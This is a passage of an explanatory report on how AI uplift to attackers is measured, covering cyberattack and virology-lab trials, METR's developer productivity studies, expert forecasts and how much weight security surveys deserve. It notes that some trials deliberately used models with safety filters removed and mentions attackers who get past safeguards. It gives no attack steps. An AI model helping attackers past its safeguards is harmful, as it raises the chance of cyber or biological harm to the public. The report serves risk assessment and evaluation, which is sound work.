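The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would be very unlikely if AI made no difference. The size of the effect is less certain. The share of people who reached the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with AI, but an approximate 95% interval that ignores the pairing runs from 24 to 76 points. AI didn't replace skill entirely, since the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without it.

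Yu and colleagues also let the AI attack the network alone. It scored 76, better than the average participant with AI, but never reached the internal network. Someone judging by the score would have concluded that human attackers add nothing, and someone judging by internal access would have concluded that the AI was not much of a threat. People and AI together got much further than either result implied. However, the AI had only one run, and an agent with a 30% chance of reaching the internal network would usually fail on a single attempt.

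The attacks outside the permitted area matter more to professional testers than to criminals, who act without permission anyway. Four participants made 87% of the AI group's 505 such attempts, so the total is weak evidence about the typical user.

The RAND trial and the later one by Yu and colleagues differ in too many ways to tell why their results differed. The later trial had more experienced participants, newer AI, and an open-ended task, any of which could have increased the effect.

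Smaller studies suggest that AI helps more with some parts of hacking than others. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reports an experiment in reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its original code. Novices with AI understood programs about as well as experts did. But AI was least useful for finding security flaws, because it raised false alarms.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a detailed case study of one student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent to attempt contest problems. It compares her with 29 people who had tried the same problems and answered a survey about the experience, and concludes that the agent made it easier to get started. The student was one of the paper's two authors and had about six years of work experience in computing, so she was not a typical novice. The study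 can't estimate how much AI helps novices in general.

### Biology and the meaning of a null result

Biology has the longest series of uplift trials, because AI developers and governments worry that chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon. The early trials tested planning on paper. In 2024, RAND randomly assigned teams playing the attacker to use either the web alone or the web and a chatbot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares past trials, reports p = 0.64 for these 15 teams. If the chatbot made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND saw would occur by chance 64% of the time. OpenAI's trial that year, with 100 biologists and students, also found only small, statistically insignificant gains.

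Results from tests without lab work have since become more worrying. The same comparison lists no significant uplift in a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 participants, but later ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet on computer-based tasks. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, a large gain of roughly three and a half times. The reported figure of 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, appears to be a ratio of odds.

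Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such gains carry over to a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks.

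The blinding was unusually thorough. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups together, and the assessors saw only code numbers. The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more striking one afterwards.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two success rates is

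(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so a headline could accurately report that the trial found no significant effect. But the interval also includes a doubling of the success rate.

If the control group's success rate were exactly right, about 66 of 1,000 similar novices would succeed without AI.

| Effect of AI | Ratio | Successes per 1,000 novices |
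|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the interval | 0.24 | 16 |
| Best estimate | 0.79 | 52 |
| No effect | 1 | 66 |
| Top of the interval | 2.62 | 172 |

The data are therefore compatible with AI preventing about 50 successes or adding more than 100. So few people succeeded that a handful more could change the conclusion. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.4 instead of 0.79.

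The trial was too small because its planners expected far more people to succeed. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1. The result rules out a 40% success rate for these novices, but not a ratio of 2.1. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people per group, four times as many as the trial had.

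Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all five tasks gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it makes better use of the data than a comparison of completion rates, since only nine people completed the sequence.

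The computer-based study and the laboratory trial used models of about the same generation, so better AI can't explain the gap between their results. A more likely explanation is that a chatbot can supply a correct answer on a screen more easily than it can teach someone to handle cells. Most capability tests in biology also consist of written questions, so they have the same weakness as the computer-based study.

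The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the laboratory trial. A finding of little uplift is in those companies' interest. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The trial was also registered in advance and blinded, which left little opportunity to influence the result.

### How trials can mislead

A trial can underestimate a model because its participants use it badly. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to analyse. A determined group with months to practise might get more help. Still, people who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so more use alone wouldn't necessarily have helped. Bad prompting also belongs in any estimate of what an ordinary novice would gain.

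A trial's results can also depend on the model's safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters, and Yu and colleagues chose a setup that rarely refused requests. Such trials may overestimate how much a well-protected commercial chatbot would help an attacker, but they are a better guide to attackers who use open models or have found a way past the safeguards. A trial with every safeguard switched on may underestimate how much AI helps those attackers.

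Artificial tasks can also understate or overstate how much AI helps. The laboratory trial gave novices a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so it didn't test whether they could set one up. If AI helps with that as well, the trial measured only part of the uplift. If most novices would fail to set up a laboratory with or without AI, better performance inside one would lead to very few extra successes in the real world.

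The participants are unrealistic too, since researchers can't recruit a random sample of criminals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls a truly representative group "probably impossible" for such a study, and recommends recording participants' backgrounds to learn how different people use AI. Paid volunteers may give up sooner than someone who expects to make money from a crime, or they may be better educated than most criminals.

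Control groups are also becoming harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95% had used AI for that work in the past year. If the trial's participants were similar, the control group had to work without their usual tools. Such a trial still measures uplift, but it overestimates the difference between today's attackers and equally talented people who had learned to work without AI.

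The most serious problem is that models improve faster than researchers can publish. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) appeared in a journal in June 2026 with the same click rates as in 2024. By then, the main models it tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were well out of date. If AISI's 4.7-month doubling time held, models could handle hacking tasks about eight times as long in November 2026 as when RAND's trial began in September 2025.

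If an old model helped phishers, a newer one probably does too. But a null result for an old model is weak evidence about newer ones, even if the trial was large and well run.

### Where trials and surveys agree

Trials support the surveys best on phishing. Roughly half of the respondents to the SANS, O'Reilly and Bitdefender surveys reported AI-generated phishing or similar attacks. The trials show that AI can produce persuasive messages for a few cents, so attackers would have good reason to use it, but they can't show whether those respondents had correctly identified AI.

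The trials also show differences between types of attack, which the surveys mostly miss. SANS respondents reported AI-enabled phishing and AI-enabled exploitation of software flaws at similar rates, but in trials with models from 2025 or earlier, the evidence that AI helped was much stronger for phishing than for hacking by people with limited skill.

The trials don't test some popular survey claims. For example, none of the trials described here compared malware made with and without AI, so they can't be used to check the Darktrace finding about more successful malware.

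When Bitdefender ran its survey in mid-2026, the respondents who said that AI mainly improved social engineering were closest to what trials had found by then. The result from Yu and colleagues that November gives more support to respondents who thought AI was strengthening every stage of an attack, but it comes from only 40 people on one test network.

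## How practitioners' judgements of AI compare with measurement

The people who answer security surveys rarely take part in hacking trials, so researchers cannot check the survey answers against trial results. In a few other fields, researchers have collected both people's judgements about AI and measurements of the same thing. Programming is the most useful case because the programmers were judging a tool they had used themselves.

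### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

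The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 16 developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the sample was so small, and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

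The measured times that contradicted the developers' impression came from their own reports of how long they had spent on each task. The developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be no better than chance. They went wrong in judging how long the same task would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse, which they couldn't observe.

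One possible reason is that AI made the work easier without making it quicker. The developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. Some said working with AI took less effort. That could make the work feel quicker than it was, although the trial didn't test this explanation.

The outside experts did even worse, despite being offered up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. Their error is partly understandable, because two earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56%, and the experts' forecasts fall about midway between them. Those experiments used set exercises instead of people's real work, and the experts may have assumed that the results would carry over to large, mature projects whose developers already knew the code well. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising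 from such projects to small or unfamiliar ones, where AI could easily have sped people up.

The trial matters for security surveys because developers who used AI themselves were wrong about the direction of its effect. Darktrace's respondents faced a harder question when asked whether AI was making malware more successful, because they had to judge attackers' use of AI rather than their own.

Security professionals may not make the same mistake, however. A defender who never uses the attacker's chatbot can't confuse its convenience with its speed, so the error could be larger, smaller or in the other direction. There is also little evidence on the question. In a later report on its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) says it knows of no other study with both survey and field-experiment results for the same people on the same measure.

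### What changed with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust this kind of experiment. Among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect.

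The true speed-up was probably larger than measured, according to METR (2026), because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

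A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers keep a few tasks out of it. For example, a developer might have nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't shorten and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. AI would reduce the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but a trial that left out the long task would measure no saving.

By November 2026, METR was trying out a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compares two models, so it can't show how people would have done without AI, but it suggests that measurements made with older tools, such as the slowdown found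 with early 2025 tools, quickly go out of date.

People's own estimates have also risen. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as a minor dashboard that would have taken days to build.

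Some of these answers seem too high. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of ten times or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain in value. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, although they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts could also be overrepresented.

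Large gains from coding agents are much more plausible now than they were in early 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that the agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, based on the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

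A programmer can also judge their own speed correctly but misjudge what it achieves. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, the extra code piled up at review, which took longer and led to more changes needing revision. An attacker who writes phishing emails faster may likewise have no more time to exploit the passwords they collect.

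### Biology experts erred in both directions

Experts can also underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments only after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

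The timing mattered because the experts' estimate of epidemic risk depended on whether AI had reached that score. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached it. The 1.5% is also a judgement, but a risk assessor who accepted the experts' timeline would have kept using 0.3% when their own estimate for the actual situation was five times as high.

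Forecasts of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were wrong in the opposite direction. Before they knew the results, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated how many novices would complete the trial's three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared their forecasts with the results.

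| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Nearly everyone overestimated how well novices would do, with or without AI. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn.

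The forecasters overestimated uplift if it is measured as a difference, but not clearly if it is measured as a ratio. Their overall medians imply that AI would add 15 percentage points to the success rate, which is outside the trial's approximate 95% interval of −10 to +7 points. But the trial's interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes all three forecast ratios. The virologists' ratio is very close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks when they pooled all their data, so the virologists may have made the best forecast of the ratio even though their forecasts of success were the worst.

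In separate studies, biology experts underestimated how soon AI would answer difficult questions and overestimated how often novices with AI would succeed at laboratory work. Either study alone would be misleading about which way experts err.

Between the trial's second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Defenders are in much the same position as the group without AI, because they can only imagine how much AI helps attackers.

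### Leaders and staff disagree about their own organisations

In the 2026 SANS survey, 50% of security leaders but only 36% of practitioners said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk. Both groups answered identically worded questions, and Bromiley concludes that the 14-point gap is "a real perception difference". Security professionals should find questions about their own employer easier to answer than questions about an unseen attacker.

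Even if leaders and practitioners answered identically worded questions, they may have been describing different programmes, because the two groups may have come from different organisations. SANS surveyed 536 practitioners and, with a separate questionnaire, 57 leaders. Neither Bromiley's account of the method nor the announcement by SANS Institute (2026) mentions matching leaders with their own staff. Yet in comments reported by CIO Dive, Bromiley describes leaders and staff as if they belonged to the same programme.

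Leaders could report formal programmes more often than practitioners even if every answer was correct, because the two groups may work for organisations of different sizes. People with titles such as chief information security officer tend to work for larger employers. As an invented example, suppose 60% of large organisations have a formal programme and 30% of small ones do. If two-thirds of the leaders but only a fifth of the practitioners work for large organisations, 50% of leaders and 36% of practitioners will report a programme.

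Chance could also explain some of the gap. With only 57 leaders, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just above zero to about 28 points, and that assumes both groups were random samples.

Bromiley also suggests that some leaders contradicted themselves, since 50% reported a formal programme and 44% said they were in the early stages of writing policies. But these could be entirely different people, because the two shares add up to only 94%. The practitioners' answers to the same question add up to 101%, which suggests that each respondent could pick only one option and that the total exceeds 100% because of rounding.

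Another survey also found leaders more optimistic than staff. The security company Heimdal asked 1,000 IT professionals whether their organisation had AI risk under control. TechRound reports that 29% of senior executives in the US said yes, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage that risk, and that the UK figures were 18% and 11%. Heimdal presents this as a divide within organisations, a claim that again requires the executives and staff surveyed to come from the same organisations. Still, finding the same pattern in two surveys makes it more likely that leaders really are more optimistic.

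Surveying matched pairs would be much more informative. If SANS had asked one leader and one practitioner at each of 100 organisations and got the same percentages, between 14 and 86 pairs would have disagreed about whether their employer had a programme. Researchers could then have settled each disagreement by asking to see the programme's documents.

A survey could use the same method for attacks, by asking two people at each organisation whether it had suffered a confirmed AI-enabled attack. If both people meant the same thing by "confirmed", one answer in each disagreeing pair would be wrong, so 30 disagreements among 100 pairs would mean that at least 30 of the 200 answers were wrong. Agreement wouldn't show that both people were right, since they might have read the same mistaken incident report. Until someone does this, the SANS gap is a reason to doubt that colleagues would agree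 about attackers, but it doesn't measure how often they would be wrong.

### When expert judgement is reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition can be trusted when the situation contains reliable clues and the expert has had a long time to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. They also warned that people's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to whether it's right, so counting only the respondents who "strongly agree" would not make a survey reliable.

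An expert can meet these conditions in one part of a job but not in another. Kahneman later compared anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of their actions, with radiologists, who seldom hear about the diseases they missed. Security professionals likewise get quick feedback on some of their judgements and little on others.

| Judgement | Feedback |
|---|---|
| How long a programming task will take | Clear, within hours |
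| Whether an email is a phishing attempt | Often clear, once someone checks the link or attachment |
| Whether AI saved time on a task | None, unless someone runs an experiment |
| Whether an attacker used AI | Rare |
| Whether the attack would have failed without AI | None |

AI attribution belongs near the bottom of this scale. The clues are weak and change whenever attackers switch to a new model, so an analyst who has learned to recognise one chatbot's style may have to start again with the next. Analysts hardly ever find out that they have wrongly blamed AI or failed to spot it. Investigators at AI developers get better feedback, but few survey respondents have that job.

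Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands. A milder version of this could occur in security statistics if analysts record doubtful cases as AI-enabled and then take the resulting rise in the published total as confirmation that they were right.

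Many organisations lack feedback even on things they could measure. In the SANS survey, only 25% of practitioners said they track the share of real threats that their own AI tools catch. *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (Cicenaitė, Welsh and Neukirchen, 2026) surveyed 130 Icelandic organisations and found that about 70% felt at least partly protected against ransomware, while 37% of those asked about security audits had never had one. Their confidence may be justified, but organisations that never test their defences will mostly discover weaknesses when they are attacked.

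The biology forecasts give mild support to the idea that feedback improves judgement. Superforecasters, who get regular scores for their predictions, came closer to the trial's results than specialists who don't, but the groups were small and the differences weren't statistically significant. After forecasters saw the results, their median forecast for the AI group in a repeat of the trial in 2026 was 7%, close to the 5.2% observed in the original. This is clearer evidence that feedback helps, though nobody has yet checked the forecast against a new trial.

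### Why a fixed discount doesn't work

Marking expert opinion down by a standard amount would not correct these errors, because they vary in size and direction. The forecast that 27% of novices with AI would succeed was about five times too high, but the same people's forecast of 12% for novices without AI was less than twice the actual rate. The forecast for the virology test underestimated AI, which reached the predicted level at least five years early.

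Dividing the developers' estimate can't correct it, because half or even a tenth of a 20% time saving is still a saving, and the developers had lost time. Subtracting 39 percentage points would give the right answer for early 2025, but would soon have been wrong. If the 18% saving among returning developers in the second trial is accurate, a developer who still said "20% faster" would have been almost right, and subtracting 39 points would have turned that answer into a 19% slowdown.

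Practitioners' errors may lean towards overestimating AI. METR notes that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains from AI than experiments have. Respondents' better tools could explain part of the difference, since most of the surveys are newer than the experiments, but it is still a reason to suspect that people exaggerate what AI does for them. Security professionals, however, are estimating what AI does for attackers, and no study has measured whether those estimates are too high or too low.

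## How much weight a survey should carry in a risk assessment

No fixed discount turns a survey result into an estimate of uplift, but a risk assessor still has to decide how far the result should change their mind. One way to decide is to use the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

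The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that uplift is large, meaning that AI at least doubles the harm from some type of attack. The odds are then 30 to 70, or 0.43. In a new survey, 78% of organisations report seeing AI-enabled attacks. The assessor judges that such a result was 95% likely if uplift is large and 80% likely if it is small. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or 1.19, which raises the odds to 0.51 and the assessor's probability of large uplift to 34%.

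The survey has so little effect because its result would probably have appeared whether uplift is large or small. Attackers use chatbots whether or not the chatbots make them more successful, and a respondent can truthfully answer yes after a single AI-written email in a year. A trial in which people with AI did much better than people without it would be stronger evidence, because that result might have an 80% chance of appearing if uplift is large and only a 10% chance if it is small. That ratio of 8 would raise the belief that uplift is large from 30% to 77%.

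| Evidence | Chance if uplift is large | Chance if uplift is small | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with a high figure, such as 78% | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 34% |
| The same survey with a low figure | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Trial that finds a large effect | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% |
| Small trial that finds no significant effect | 64% | 95% | 0.67 | 22% |

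With these numbers, a low survey figure would have been much more informative than a high one, because it would have been surprising. But a low figure is easy to explain away, as Team8 did when it attributed its own figure of one in four to the difficulty of detecting AI-driven attacks. If that explanation makes a low figure just as likely when uplift is large as when it is small, then a high figure is also equally likely in both cases, because the survey has to produce one or the other. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the survey provides no evidence about uplift.

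Trials can be weak evidence too. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore had about a 64% chance of finding no significant effect if AI doubled the odds, compared with about 95% if AI made no difference. Finding no significant effect should lower a 30% belief that AI doubles the odds only to 22%. An assessor should also move a trial's likelihood ratio closer to 1 if its task only loosely resembles the attack in question.

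People will disagree about the 80% in the survey example, which is the chance of a high figure even if the uplift is small. Someone who puts that chance at 50% gets a ratio of 1.9 and a belief of 45%. For the survey to carry as much weight as the trial, the chance would have to be about 12%, which is hard to defend when ordinary phishing is enough to make an organisation answer yes.

### Why five surveys count as little more than one

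Several surveys with similar results look more convincing than one. They would be, if their errors were independent. But respondents to different surveys have read the same headlines, answer similarly broad questions and have the same trouble recognising AI. If the errors of k surveys correlate with one another at r, the effective number of independent surveys is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five surveys whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent surveys. This comes from the variance of an average, which gives n surveys with correlation r an effective number of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), or 5 ÷ 4.2 in this case. Adding more surveys hardly helps, because averaging reduces the errors that differ between surveys but leaves the errors they share. The effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 1.25 here.

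An assessor who wrongly treated the five surveys as independent would multiply the odds by 1.19 five times, raising the 30% belief to 50%. A rough shortcut is to count them as 1.2 surveys and multiply the odds by 1.19 to the power of 1.2, which gives a belief of between 34% and 35%. The 1.2 assumes that r is 0.8, which is a guess because nobody has measured r for these surveys. But even if r were 0.3, the five surveys would count as 2.3 and raise the belief only to 39%.

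Repeating one survey adds no evidence, because the copies correlate perfectly and the formula gives an effective number of 1. This applies to every news story about the 78%, and to the two entries in the OECD's incident monitor that came from Bitdefender's survey.

A large sample provides less evidence than its size suggests when respondents' errors are correlated. If the errors of Darktrace's 1,540 respondents correlated with one another at only 0.1, the formula would count them as about ten independent people.

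### Where a survey falls in schemes for grading evidence

Many medical organisations use GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Findings from randomised trials start at high, and those from observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, disagreement between studies, or evidence that answers the question only indirectly. An opinion survey about attackers has no comparison group and doesn't measure harm, so it would almost certainly be rated very low as evidence that AI helps attackers.

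Mengesha and colleagues propose four tiers for estimating harm from AI, and how many people or organisations are exposed to it.

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the number, as with official filings of vehicle crashes |
| 2 | Combined proxies | Several partial sources together allow an estimate |
| 3 | Expert elicitation | No public data allow even a rough estimate, so specialists give a plausible range |
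| 4 | Abstention | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

Surveys have a place in tier 2. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data on age with survey data on exposure to scams to estimate how many people have been exposed to fraud with cloned voices. For example, if a country had 10 million people over 65 and 5% of survey respondents in that age group reported a cloned-voice scam call, the estimate would be 500,000 people. This would measure exposure but not harm or uplift.

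An opinion survey doesn't reach even tier 3 as a measure of uplift, because respondents who tick "agree" haven't given a range for anything. An assessor with no other evidence should therefore abstain, which Mengesha and colleagues count as a valid finding. They also base confidence in the whole result on its most uncertain input, so a good count of breaches can't make up for a poor estimate of exposure.

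An apparent trend between two survey estimates can easily disappear once their uncertainties are combined. Suppose two annual estimates of the number of victims could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent. The ratio between the two years could then be wrong by a factor of about 2.7, so an apparent doubling would be compatible with anything from a 25% fall to a fivefold rise.

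### How official assessments use surveys

The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses surveys mainly where people can describe their own experience. In the section on crime involving AI-generated content, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of UK adults reported having seen deepfake pornographic images, and another, of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Victims may not know about every such image, but they are in a much better position to answer than a security manager who has to guess which tools a criminal used.

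Bengio and colleagues say the evidence that attackers have adopted AI for cyberattacks comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence. They judge AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. They think its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other factors. They leave open whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

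AI developers' safety frameworks depend on what a particular model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe three such frameworks. OpenAI treats a model as "High capability" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, Anthropic bases its safety levels partly on capability thresholds, and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". In 2025 all three companies released models with extra safeguards against biological or chemical misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models had reached the relevant level, but they added the safeguards because their tests couldn't rule it out.

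A survey of security professionals has almost no role in a decision about an unreleased model, because the respondents have never used it and can report only on attackers who used older ones. Murray and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for not measuring risk, which leaves a developer unable to tell how much risk its safeguards remove. A survey wouldn't measure that either.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves more to the developer's judgement. According to Mengesha and colleagues, one of its measures requires providers of the riskiest models to gather and analyse data after release, by a range of internal and external methods, but doesn't specify how to analyse the data. A provider that included an industry survey would have to decide how much weight to give it.

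Survey figures may also enter a risk assessment indirectly, through its baseline, the estimate of how much harm attackers do without AI. Murray and colleagues built their baseline from data from police, government agencies, the security press, consultancies and security vendors, and found that sources often gave widely different values for the same statistic. If some of those values came from surveys, the baseline includes the surveys' errors, and a reader is unlikely to notice them.

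### Structured elicitation

Security professionals know a lot that an opinion survey doesn't capture, and structured elicitation is a way to collect that knowledge. Researchers ask a small group of specialists to estimate specific quantities, state their uncertainty and give their reasons, then reconcile or combine the answers. In some methods, they also score the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. One of the oldest methods is Delphi, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes as repeated rounds of estimates with anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

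Google's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) is a good example of asking experts about their own work. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues recruited ten offensive-security experts from Google and chose 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. Each expert received a detailed, stage-by-stage account of two attacks and estimated how many working days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The experts gave ranges instead of single numbers and rated their own confidence.

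For seven of the attacks, two experts each made an estimate, then saw the other's estimate and reasoning and could revise their own. For the other six, one expert made the estimate and a second commented on it anonymously.

On average, weaponization (preparing the malware or other tools for the attack) accounted for 36% of the cost, and reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) accounted for 19%. Weaponization made up at least a tenth of the total cost in nine of the 13 attacks.

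The experts assumed that the attacker had no AI, so these figures are a baseline and don't measure uplift. But an assessor can use them to calculate what a given uplift would change. If AI halved the cost of weaponization in an attack with the average split of costs, and changed nothing else, the attack would cost 18% less, and the same budget would pay for about 22% more attacks. A survey that reports widespread worry about AI malware doesn't provide figures for this kind of calculation.

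Rodriguez and colleagues picked attacks with exceptionally high impact, so their cost estimates may not apply to everyday crime, and nobody compared the estimates with what the real attackers spent. A single attack can also dominate an average. The estimated average cost of the final stage, in which attackers carry out their objective, was $525,000 with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it.

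### Estimating uplift with a panel

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, have asked experts about uplift itself. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour pilot on one step of an attack, in which a criminal gang creates malware and installs it at a large company. They told the experts that the gang would succeed 25% of the time without AI, an estimate from professional forecasters. The experts then saw five hacking problems of increasing difficulty and were asked, for each one, how likely the gang was to succeed if that was the hardest problem its AI model could solve.

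The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. They put the gang's chance of success at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest problems. If every other part of the attack stayed the same, going from 25% to 30–35% would increase expected harm by 20% to 40%.

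The researchers had to exclude two experts who had misunderstood the question, as conversations with them after the workshop confirmed. Respondents to a mass survey surely misread questions too, but nobody follows up with them to check.

Later in 2025, Murray and colleagues applied a longer version of the method to a complete ransomware attack on a small company. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each expert was to consider ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, at five levels of AI capability, for a total of up to 50 cases. For each case, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. After a discussion led by superforecasters, all the experts estimated again.

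| | Typical opinion survey | Structured elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is AI making attacks more successful? | How likely is this gang to succeed with this model? |
| Information | Whatever the respondent happens to know | The same baseline and documents for everyone |
| Answer | Agree or disagree | A best guess, a range and reasons |
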